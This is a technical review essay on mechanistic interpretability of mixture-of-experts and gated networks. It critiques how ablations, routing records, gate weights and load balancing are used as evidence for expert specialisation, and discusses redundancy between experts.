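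Anthony compares roles by description instead, and reports that every run has one dominant state and at least one that leans towards Oac. This is weaker evidence of a stable structure than it sounds because, barring ties, some state must win most often and some state must lean towards Oac more than the others do, even in a network whose states differ only by accident. A stricter test would set a threshold in advance, such as an average Oac probability above 0.9, and count the runs with a state that passed it.

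The two roles also don't stay separate across runs. In the main run, state 1 is the Oac specialist and state 4 is the general-purpose state, but in seeds 2, 4 and 5 the state that wins most often is also the Oac-leaning one. In seed 1, the Oac-leaning state never wins. The runs therefore share uneven use of the states more than a particular split of the work. Uneven use doesn't guarantee a better network. In seed 5, one state dominates and three never win, yet the deliberation pathway barely outperforms the intuition pathway.

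### The case for specialised states

Anthony concludes that the pathway contains parts with different functions, and assigns a role to each state in the main run. State 1 handles Oac, mostly for syllogisms whose second premise is a "no" or "some are not" statement. State 2 contributes "all" and "no" conclusions, state 4 is general-purpose, and state 5 handles syllogisms with "no" premises. State 3 is unused. The main causal evidence is that removing state 1 raises the error on Oac from 0.0903 to 0.1754. Anthony takes this as evidence of "functional specialization rather than cosmetic clustering", but denies that the states are explicit rules or that the network has been shown to reason as people do.

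*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* gives some reason to expect specialisation in a network like this. In its experiments with small networks, modules specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when resources were scarce. Resources are scarce here, with four units per state. It is less clear that the nine responses are separable, since a single pair of premises often draws five or six of them from different people.

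The Oac result is the best evidence in the study, and it shows more than the overall drop in correlation. Squared errors can be added across responses, so we can use them to check how concentrated the damage was. Removing state 1 raised the mean squared error on Oac by 0.0226, and the mean over all nine responses by 0.0082. If both figures cover the same 13 items, Oac accounts for about 31% of the added squared error and the other eight responses for 69%. Oac's share would be 11% if the damage were spread evenly, so the damage is somewhat concentrated there.

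Some damage elsewhere is unavoidable because the nine probabilities must sum to one, so any probability taken from Oac goes to other responses. But if removing state 1 had only moved probability out of Oac, Oac would have had at least half of the total squared change. Its 31% share suggests that the removal also disturbed the balance among the other responses, though this is a rough guide because the change in error can differ from the change in prediction.

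A larger gap in the evidence is that Anthony doesn't compare state 1's effect on Oac with the other states' effects. Of the 45 combinations of state and response, Anthony gives the error after removal for only one, state 1 and Oac. Removing state 5 raised the mean squared error over all nine responses by 0.0233. If that increase were spread evenly, the error on Oac would rise slightly more than it does after removing state 1, the supposed Oac specialist. Removing state 4 raised the average error by 0.0640, nearly three times the increase on Oac from removing state 1. Removing state 4 or state 5 may have had little effect on Oac, which would support the claim about state 1, but the averages can't show whether it did.

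The value of 0.1754 also needs checking. It equals, to four decimal places, the increase in overall error when state 4 is removed (0.2700 − 0.0946). The match may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, and the case for state 1 depends heavily on this value.

State 5's role fits its ablation result poorly. Much of the evidence for the role is that state 5 wins on all four syllogisms with two "no" premises. All four were in the training set, so they can't have contributed to the damage on the test items. Yet removing state 5 had the second-largest effect on the test items, even though the gate always preferred another state for them. State 5 must therefore affect those items in a way that its list of wins doesn't describe.

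Thirteen items are few for distinctions this fine. Across the five cross-validation folds, each with 12 or 13 syllogisms, the intact deliberation pathway's correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. This range shows how much results can vary between sets of this size, but it is not an error bar for the ablations, because they compare the same items before and after each removal and the folds also involved separate training. The difference between the drops for states 1 and 2, about 0.005, means very little. The collapse after removing state 4 is much less likely to depend on a few unusual items, but repeating even that test on all 64 syllogisms would have taken almost no compute.

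Renormalisation makes that collapse harder to interpret. The error without state 4 is 0.27, which is worse than guessing. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's percentages imply that a network that ignored the premises and gave every response a probability of one ninth would have an error of at most about 0.25 on any of the syllogisms. The altered pathway must therefore be giving high probabilities to responses that few people chose.

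This is what we would expect if renormalising had amplified states with extreme outputs, like state 1's near-certainty about Oac, on items where training had given them little weight. Removing state 4 would then both eliminate its own contribution and introduce confident errors from the states that replaced it, and the reported figure combines these effects. Mean ablation of state 4 would help separate them, because the other states would keep their original weights.

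There is also no random control. The other four removals give some idea of how much damage to expect from losing any one state, but they can't show whether the boundaries between states matter. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used a random control in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They sorted the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, then compared the effect of removing each cluster with the effect of removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were more important than the random groups more often than chance would predict, but the average cluster was not always more important.

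A similar control would be easy to build here. The five states have 20 units in total, and there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them. Comparing the effects of zeroing random sets of four units with those of zeroing a whole state would show whether the four units that share a gate weight form a special group. If random sets did similar damage to similar responses, dividing the units into states would be convenient for the experimenter but wouldn't help describe how the network works.

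### Unequal importance and division of labour

Suppose a network has two memory blocks and a single task, to recall which value was paired with a given key. Zeroing the first block reduces recall to chance, while zeroing the second changes almost nothing. This shows that the blocks are not equally important, but it provides no evidence that they do different jobs. The second block might do nothing at all, and testing only one task cannot reveal whether it has another function.

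Evidence that the blocks divide the work would require at least two tasks and a double dissociation between them. Blocks that divide the work, even perfectly, could be equally important overall, or they could differ greatly in importance if one task were much easier than the other to do without its block.

Each of the five drops in correlation in Anthony's main run is a total over all nine responses. The same totals could come from states with separate functions or from states that all perform the same function to different extents. State 4's drop is five times as large as state 1's, so state 4 is more important on these items, but this doesn't show that state 4 is a generalist or state 1 a specialist. Showing that would require breaking the totals down by response, and the only such figure available is the one for state 1 and Oac.

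Hod and colleagues build this distinction into their method. They describe an ideal modular network in which every sub-task is necessary, only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and each group carries out only one. Measuring the damage after a removal, which they call importance, helps test the first two conditions but can't establish the third, because a group that carried out five sub-tasks would also be important. They therefore measure separately whether the neurons in a group respond to the same features of the input. An earlier version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* scores specialisation directly, from 1 for a module fully specialised in its own sub-task to −1 for one fully specialised in the other module's. On this scale, a module that serves both sub-tasks equally would fall in the middle, however much damage its removal caused.

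Signs of specialisation in a network's activity don't guarantee that removals will have separate effects. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, 30% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks. But when the researchers removed the units assigned to each task, their index of double dissociation was 0.00, because damage to the other task overwhelmed the selective effect. In another type, where 74% of units were specialised by the same measure, the index was 0.59.

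Saha and colleagues then looked for the division elsewhere in the first type of network. They removed directions in the network's activity, each of which could involve many units, rather than the units themselves. The index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions no longer had to be at right angles. The network had separated the two tasks, but along directions that did not correspond to its units. The same could be true of a gated mixture. If a full table for Anthony's network showed that removing any state damaged all nine responses alike, the states would not be specialized, but the network might still keep the responses separate in combinations of units that span several states.

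## What gate weights do and do not reveal

Many claims about what experts do are based on routing records, which take very little compute to collect. One run over a set of texts shows which experts the router selected for each token and with what weights, whereas removing every expert in turn from a model with 16 layers of 64 experts takes 1,024 runs. But the router computes its scores before any expert in the layer has run, so the records show what reaches an expert, not what the expert does with it. If an expert is selected far more often in legal text than elsewhere, the records alone don't establish that it does specifically legal work.

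### Winners, weights and outputs

The crudest measure counts how often each component receives the largest gate weight and ignores all the other weights. This is how one of Anthony's gated states could have a count of zero even though removing it did the most damage. For top-k models, researchers usually count how often each expert is among the k selected. This includes experts ranked below first, but it counts the lowest-ranked selected expert the same as the highest.

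In some models, the selected experts with lower gate weights may matter little. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) examined a DeepSeekMoE model in which each token uses two shared experts and six of 64 routed ones. When they kept only the top-weighted routed expert, perplexity rose by just 5%, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.05 nats. The other five add little on average, although particular tokens may still need them.

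Their other evidence is weaker. They compared the token's vector after the layer when one routed expert was used with the vector when all six were used, and found a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 in some layers (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Both vectors include the vector that entered the layer, which raises the similarity whatever the experts do. Suppose the incoming vector has length 10, and two experts produce outputs of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other. Adding each output separately to the incoming vector gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the similarity between the outputs themselves is 0.

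Even a complete record of gate weights covers only one factor in the product gᵢEᵢ, and a low weight on a large output can add more than a high weight on a small one. For this reason Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, do not use gate weight to find the text on which an expert is most active. They rank passages by

gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖

which is the length of the vector that the expert adds to the token's vector. Selection, they argue, only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and its output may still be close to zero.

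This is a better measure of activity, but a large addition isn't necessarily useful. It may point in a direction that later layers don't use, another expert may cancel it, or it may make the correct next token less likely. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the loss.

### Similar vectors go to similar experts

A further objection applies however carefully a researcher records the weights. The router multiplies a token's hidden vector h by a matrix P to get one score per expert, so the scores of two tokens differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ). Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick split the difference between the two vectors into a part that lies along the r directions in which the hidden vectors vary most, and a remainder. If Π is the projection that keeps only the first part, and I leaves a vector unchanged, their Proposition 1 is

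‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the difference between the tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a difference. The second term is the router's response to the rest of the difference, which is small if the hidden vectors vary mostly along the main directions. In that case, two tokens that are nearly the same along those directions must get nearly the same scores.

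This inequality includes nothing about the experts. If all the experts in one layer were replaced with random numbers, that layer's router would still make the same choices on a given text, and a chart of those choices by subject would look just as orderly. Orderly routing therefore can't show whether the experts have distinct functions.

Routing and function may well be related in a trained model. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so an expert that mostly receives one kind of token can become good at processing it. Routing alone can't prove that this has happened, but other evidence could confirm it.

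The bound also doesn't imply that tokens with similar scores have similar hidden vectors. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked it on web text in five models, tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes did too. This result shows that similar hidden vectors aren't necessary to explain similar expert use, although their abstract calls them both necessary and sufficient. Similar scores also don't always lead to the same experts, because a tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied experts is the last to be activated.

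What routing can show thus depends on what the hidden vectors encode, and they do encode meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about carrying camping gear and another about sound carrying over water. They counted how many experts the word had in common across the two sentences. Because a model with few experts has more overlap by chance, they rescaled the count using the overlap expected from random selection, which is k²/N for k active experts out of N:

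score = (overlap − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, chance overlap is 0.5 experts, so one shared expert scores (1 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.33. In DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256, chance overlap is 0.25, so four shared experts score 0.48. In all six models tested, the score was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. A second experiment kept the sentence and changed the word. In these pairs, "glorious" shared more experts with "splendid" than with "notable". In most models, the differences were larger in the middle layers.

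The first experiment compares the same word used in two senses, so the token's identity can't explain the result, and routing must respond to sense as well. But the two uses have different hidden vectors, so the router could separate them even if all the experts computed the same thing.

Routing also responds to features a researcher may not have considered. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by two of the 60 models shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Repeated solutions to one problem by one model shared many more. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as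 much as the mathematical content did.

The experts a model uses can also depend on whether it is reading a prompt or writing an answer. When gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia article about Wimbledon, its later layers used almost the same experts for both. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those the model had used most on a single paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when the text included answers. Testing only on prompts would have made the other 20 experts in each of these layers seem dispensable.

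### How load balancing separates related inputs

Load balancing pushes the router to send related tokens to different experts. If a training batch contained mostly medical text, using 64 experts evenly would require spreading medical tokens across all 64. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that this discourages single-subject experts when batches are small. OLMoE's training batches held about four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument is weaker for that model unless the software balanced smaller slices of each batch separately.

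Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reach a related conclusion with a different argument. They write each hidden vector as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξᵢ varies between them. The common part adds Pμ to every token's scores, which pushes all the tokens towards the same experts. Their Proposition 2 states that a router which nearly minimises a simplified balancing penalty must make the entries of Pμ almost equal. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax weights nor the top k, so the common part then has little effect on the choice of experts. If the common part represents the subject of the batch, the penalty therefore discourages routing by subject.

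The proof assumes small scores and considers only the balancing penalty, whereas real training also rewards accurate prediction. The router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, partly suppresses the shared direction, as the proposition would suggest. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced load without a penalty. But the models also differ in other ways, including the optimiser, so the comparison can't establish whether the penalty causes the suppression.

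### The deer expert

Sorting an expert's inputs by human categories raises another problem, because a simpler property may vary with the category. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small image networks in which a gate selects two of 4, 8 or 16 experts. The networks learned to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as a pair, without category labels. They were then tested on photographs from ten classes. The images with the highest gate scores for an expert often came from one class, so someone reading the routing record might have concluded that some experts specialised in trucks, birds or planes.

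They next bypassed the gate, passed every image through every expert and ranked the images by the size of the expert's output. On the ten-class photographs, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer. On THINGS, a collection of 26,107 images covering 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy images with a lot of fine detail, whether or not they showed deer. The deer photographs shared that texture. Both rankings used output size, so measuring the expert directly did not prevent the texture from being mistaken for deer. Correcting the mistake required images in which deer and grainy texture did not go together.

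THINGS also comes with ratings on 66 dimensions derived from people's judgements of similarity. Tangtartharakul and Storrs used these to predict, for each expert, both the gate's score and the size of the expert's output. The results for a four-expert network were:

| Expert | Strongest predictors of gate score | r² | Strongest predictors of output size | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | house or furnishing, electronics | 0.475 | electronics, black | 0.144 |
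| 1 | animal, powdery or earthy | 0.531 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky | 0.125 |
| 2 | house or furnishing, transport | 0.538 | transport, long or thin | 0.200 |
| 3 | animal, food | 0.416 | animal, body part | 0.144 |

Expert 1 shows the sharpest difference between what the gate selects an expert for and what the expert responds to. The gate favours it for animals, but it responds most strongly to fine patterns, and "animal" is only the third-strongest predictor of its output size. For expert 3, "animal" is the strongest predictor of both gate score and output size. The 66 dimensions explain about half of the variation (r²) in gate scores but at most a fifth of the variation in output size, so the descriptions of what experts respond to are approximate. Some of the responses come from images that the gate would never have sent to that expert.

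A large output from an expert does not show that the expert does distinct work. When Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained simple classifiers to tell pairs of classes apart from one expert's output, the pattern of successes was very similar for all four experts. The experts preferred different images but carried much the same information about categories, so one might be able to replace another.

### A few experts that serve every subject

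Some routing records suggest that experts do not specialise by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged each expert's softmax weight over the questions in each domain. They then listed the k highest-ranked experts for each domain and, for each pair of domains, divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. This ratio averaged about 0.87 in each of three models. With k at 8, two lists that share seven experts have a ratio of 0.78 and two that share all eight have a ratio of 1, so most pairs of domains had nearly the same list.

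Wang, Xu and colleagues started with the experts that made the list in more than 80% of domains, then selected those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. They call this group the Standing Committee. It had two to five members in the layers they describe in detail. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the total gate weight, even though the model also has shared experts to handle common material. In one layer of OLMoE, two experts received 29.7%. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to committee members in several domains, while technical terms went to varying sets of other experts.

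This result probably depends partly on where they measured the weights, which was at the last token of each question unless otherwise stated. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same few words whatever the subject, so these tokens may have similar hidden vectors, in which case Proposition 1 implies that they are routed to similar experts. This would also explain why a few experts can receive most of the weight even in models trained to balance load across experts, since balancing applies to all the tokens in a batch, not to one position in a prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues supplement the exam with ordinary web text, where a shared ending should matter less. The committee also depends on k. When they reduced k in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained, and at 4, 17% did.

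They did go beyond routing with one removal experiment. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they suppressed the committee in a single layer and renormalised the other weights.

| Layer with committee removed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The removal severely damaged the model's performance. The table suggests that the model lost something more basic than knowledge or reasoning, perhaps its ability to produce an answer in the required form. It left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Of those it did answer, it got 19%, 14% and 5% right, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

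Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committee with random experts, or with equally busy experts outside it. Suppressing the experts that hold most of the weight also pushes the renormalised weights of the remaining experts far from their usual values. The experiment shows that the layer depends on its busiest experts under this method, but it doesn't establish the paper's proposal that those experts coordinate reasoning and grammar.

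### One subject, one task or many unrelated topics

Researchers disagree about whether a typical expert handles a broad subject, such as medicine, or a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues argue for the second view, which they call superposed specialisation. For example, one of their experts responds both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices. The term comes from work on individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. Concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons without much interference, so it might help for a router to send each expert topics that are as different as possible.

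Lasy and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. For each expert, they estimated which 20 features most affected whether the router selected it. They then had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment.

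These figures count against the idea that each expert has one subject, but exactly one cluster per expert is a very strict prediction. Medical text includes anatomy, diseases and procedures, and dividing features into 50 clusters could easily separate them. The observed values are about two-thirds of the way from one cluster to the random figure, so an expert's features are more closely related than chance would predict.

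The features also predict the router's selections, so the result describes what reaches an expert, not what it computes. Lasy and colleagues leave open the possibility that the router groups tokens because they need the same processing. An expert that receives eleven kinds of text might perform the same operation on all of them.

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as fine-grained task specialists, such as one that closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX and another that completes the endings of chemical and biological terms. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert made its largest additions, along with the words those additions favoured, and asked for a one-sentence label. A second language model then tried to use the label to tell 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were. Most experts in three models scored above 0.8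 on F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every positive example and raises no false alarms.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict what an expert does on new text. They took ten random experts from each of three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases for each expert from its label alone. Each case has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the expert being tested was the largest contributor or among the top eight. In 80% of cases where the prompt was written for another expert, the router did not select it.

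Two of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. A router choosing at random would pass over a given expert 87.5% of the time, so the 80% on the control prompts doesn't by itself show selectivity. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert on its own prompts, and that the expert often ranked first. A label written from one set of passages could therefore predict both when an expert would run and which word it would favour. A routing record alone can't predict both. The test doesn't show that the model needed the expert, since others might have promoted "room" without it.

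Herbst and colleagues support the fine-grained account with a further measure. They grouped the vocabulary into as few as 10 and as many as 5,000 clusters, and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take to mean that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering broad subjects. But using more clusters generally increases this kind of measure, so part of the increase would appear whatever the experts did.

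Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under different conditions and got much lower scores, 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for their own method. Herbst and colleagues had drawn their positive examples from passages with the largest additions, used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and accepted a rough match to the label. Lasy and colleagues used any passage in which the router selected the expert, made only 15% of the examples positive, and required a match in context. Answering "active" every time scores 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on the unbalanced one, so an F1 of 0.8 on the balanced test is closer to the score of a trivial strategy than it seems. The unbalanced test also favours labels that describe routing, because it measures how well a label predicts when the router will select an expert.

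The disagreement may therefore be partly about which of an expert's tokens to describe. An expert could make large additions when a bracket needs closing and very small ones on the many other tokens it receives. Someone who looked only at its strongest examples would then think it had one task, while someone who sampled all the tokens routed to it would see no clear pattern.

Some evidence also supports a modest version of the broad-subject account. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that ranked among the most important for only one kind of text. For a given kind of text, on average 13–23% of a layer's experts had more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66–83% of them. The router also tended to favour experts for the kinds of text whose neurons those experts held, with median rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across six models.

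Some of that agreement arises because the importance score includes the gate weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router used each expert, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Routing preferences carry some information about what is inside an expert, but far too little to determine its function.

Under the three accounts, removing an expert should have different effects. If the expert covers a broad subject, performance should worsen throughout that subject. If it performs one task, performance should worsen wherever that task occurs, whatever the subject. If it handles a collection of unrelated topics, performance should worsen on several narrow kinds of text but not on closely related text. An experiment that measures only the average loss on mathematics, medicine and code could miss the last two patterns, because a large effect on closing brackets, for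 example, may barely change the average for a whole subject.

### Using routing to choose what to remove

If routing records show that the router never selects an expert on a text, zeroing that expert can't change how the model processes the text. For experts that the router does select, the records are most useful for narrowing down which experts and groups of experts to test. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, which form 523,776 possible pairs, and no one can test every larger group.

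Counting how often the router selects each expert can be good enough for deciding which experts to discard. *UMoE* (2026) describes a method for adapting a model to one field. It replaces the experts that seem least relevant with slightly altered copies of those it keeps, then trains the model on material from the field. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and mathematical text, the method raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks by 4.78 points when it ranked experts by these counts. But because the model was trained after the experts were selected, the gain doesn't show what each expert did in the original model or how much damage removing it would have caused.

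The difference between an expert's use on the task of interest and its use on other text is a better guide to choosing candidates than its total use, which would mainly pick out experts used heavily on all kinds of text. The text should include the model's own answers as well as prompts, because gpt-oss-20b routed the two so differently. A second list based on gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ is also useful because it can catch experts that the router rarely selects but that make large additions when selected.

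Researchers then have to fix the list of candidates before they see what damage removal does, and test the candidates on different text. Salomone and colleagues fixed theirs by registering groups of experts before masking them. Removal is essential because a plausible list can still be wrong. Engmann and colleagues found no routing statistic averaged over a body of text that reliably predicted which active expert would do more damage when removed at a given token.

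## Redundancy and the link between gate statistics and damage

Researchers often shrink a language model by deleting the experts that the router selects least often or that have the smallest outputs. They assume they can judge an expert's usefulness by these measures. Engmann, Adriano and Giese's negative result at single tokens challenges that assumption. Redundancy is one likely reason for the result, because removing a working component can look harmless when others can do the same work.

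### The token-level audit

Engmann and colleagues used three models. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses 8 per token. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 layers and uses 4 of 60 routed experts per token, plus a shared one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 27 layers, all but the first with experts, and uses 6 of 64 routed experts per token, plus two shared ones. For each expert, they computed four statistics over a set of encyclopedia articles: how often the router selected it, the average size of its activations, the standard deviation of its activations, and its average gate weight when selected. They tested each statistic at five layers in each model, for a total of 60 combinations.

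For each combination, they took 200 token positions. At each position they zeroed the active routed expert with the highest value of the statistic and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose, then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic predicts damage, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They measured this with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more damage at 58% of positions.

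Twenty tests per model would produce about one false positive at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so the study required p < 0.0025 and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so is less influenced by a few extreme tokens. None of the 60 combinations passed both tests. The largest effect, 0.222, was for the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer. It passed the first test (p = 0.002) but had a Wilcoxon p of 0.036, so the study classed it as noise.

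To check that the method could detect anything, they repeated it using each expert's gate weight at the token in question instead of an average over the articles. This gave one result they counted as significant, at OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). A pruning method couldn't use this weight to choose experts in advance, because computing it requires processing the token up to that layer.

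### How strong the negative result is

The 95% intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, so Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero. With 200 positions and their threshold, the main test would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about 40% of the time, and an effect of 0.1 about 5%.

They argue that the significant result for the token's own gate weight rules out a lack of statistical power. But that result has a Wilcoxon p of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that set of tests, so it should have failed by the same standard that eliminated the Qwen result. If the Wilcoxon threshold were 0.05, both results would pass. The two effects are almost the same size, so there is little reason to treat one as signal and the other as noise.

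Adding up the results across layers and models gives a slightly different picture:

| Statistic | Positive effects, out of 15 | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| How often the expert is selected | 10 | 0.03 |
| Average size of activations | 14 | 0.06 |
| Average gate weight when selected | 8 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 12 | 0.06 |
| Gate weight at the token itself | 13 | 0.08 |

The average size of an expert's activations probably carries a little information about the damage from removing it, almost as much as the gate weight at the token. The evidence is only suggestive, because results from different layers may share token positions and so may not be independent. Even if the effect is real, it is far too small to predict which of two experts matters more at a particular token.

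The audit also has limits, most of which Engmann and colleagues acknowledge. It removes one expert at one position, whereas pruning deletes many experts for all text and is often followed by retraining. All three models use at most 12.5% of their routed experts at a time, and the statistics may work better in models with fewer, larger experts. They also recorded only the loss on the next token, so they would have missed any damage that attention carried to later tokens.

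### Removing seven of eight active experts

Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with those that had the highest gate weights. They did this at 500 token positions for each layer and number of experts. The average rise in loss, in nats, was:

| Layer | 1 of 8 removed | 2 of 8 removed | 4 of 8 removed | 7 of 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
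| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts at any tested layer from 0 to 9 raises the loss by at most 0.083 nats, or perplexity by about 9%. At layer 15, the last layer, the same removal raises perplexity by 54%. If almost every removal in the earlier layers is nearly harmless, no statistic can separate important experts from unimportant ones very well there.

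These averages hide large increases in loss on a few tokens. If the loss is unchanged on 95 tokens and rises by 2 nats on each of five others, the average rise is 0.1 nats and the median is zero. In OLMoE, with seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 nats at every tested layer, including layer 15. But at the worst 5% of positions in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, so the probability of the actual next token fell to a fourteenth of its original value or less. Those 25 or so positions account for at least 0.13 nats of the 0.431-nat average rise. Even in layer 9, the loss at the worst 5% of positions rose by at least 0.7 nats, at least halving the probability. If the affected tokens turned out to be mostly dates, for example, the removed experts would have a fairly specific function.

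Each of these experiments altered a single layer, and a model that still works after a removal in any one layer may fail when the removal is made in all of them. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues limited the number of experts that OLMoE could use for each token and prompted it to complete facts, such as the capital of Canada. With three experts, the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely words for 81% of prompts, close to the 83% for the intact model. With one expert, the share fell to between 15% and 19%.

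### Why a large contribution may not affect the loss

Engmann and colleagues found that in Qwen1.5-MoE the length of an expert's contribution, gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖, correlates with its gate weight across the 60 routed experts, at 0.56 to 0.74 depending on the layer. Some correlation is unavoidable because the gate weight is a factor in the length. The length correlated much less with the expert's effect on the next-token logits, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the four later layers tested.

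A small removal changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ −gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the expert's output. The gate weight gives no information about the angle. Suppose the gradient has length 2 and two experts each have an output of length 1. If the first has a gate weight of 0.3 but its output is at right angles to the gradient, removing it has no effect to this approximation. If the second has a weight of only 0.1 but a cos θ of −0.5, removing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats. When cos θ is positive, removing the expert lowers the loss, and this can even turn a wrong answer into a right one.

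Removing one expert changed the layer's output, on average, 41 times as much in OLMoE's last layer as in its first, and about 38 times as much in Qwen1.5-MoE's. But the gate weight did not predict damage in Qwen's last layer, so larger outputs in later layers don't by themselves explain OLMoE's sensitivity at layer 15.

### Two components that can do the same job

A removal can also cost nothing because another component does the same work. Suppose that components A and B can each do a job on their own, and that the loss rises by 1 if neither does it:

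| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 0 | 0 |
| **A removed** | 0 | 1 |

Removing A costs nothing, and neither does removing B. An experimenter who stopped there would get the same two zeros from a pair of components that did nothing at all. The joint removal tells these cases apart, and the interaction term measures the difference:

I = ΔL(A and B) − ΔL(A) − ΔL(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

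If A and B did separate jobs and removing either one alone caused damage of 0.5, removing both would cause damage of 1 and the interaction would be zero. If they were two steps of one calculation, removing either or both would cause damage of 1, and the interaction would be −1.

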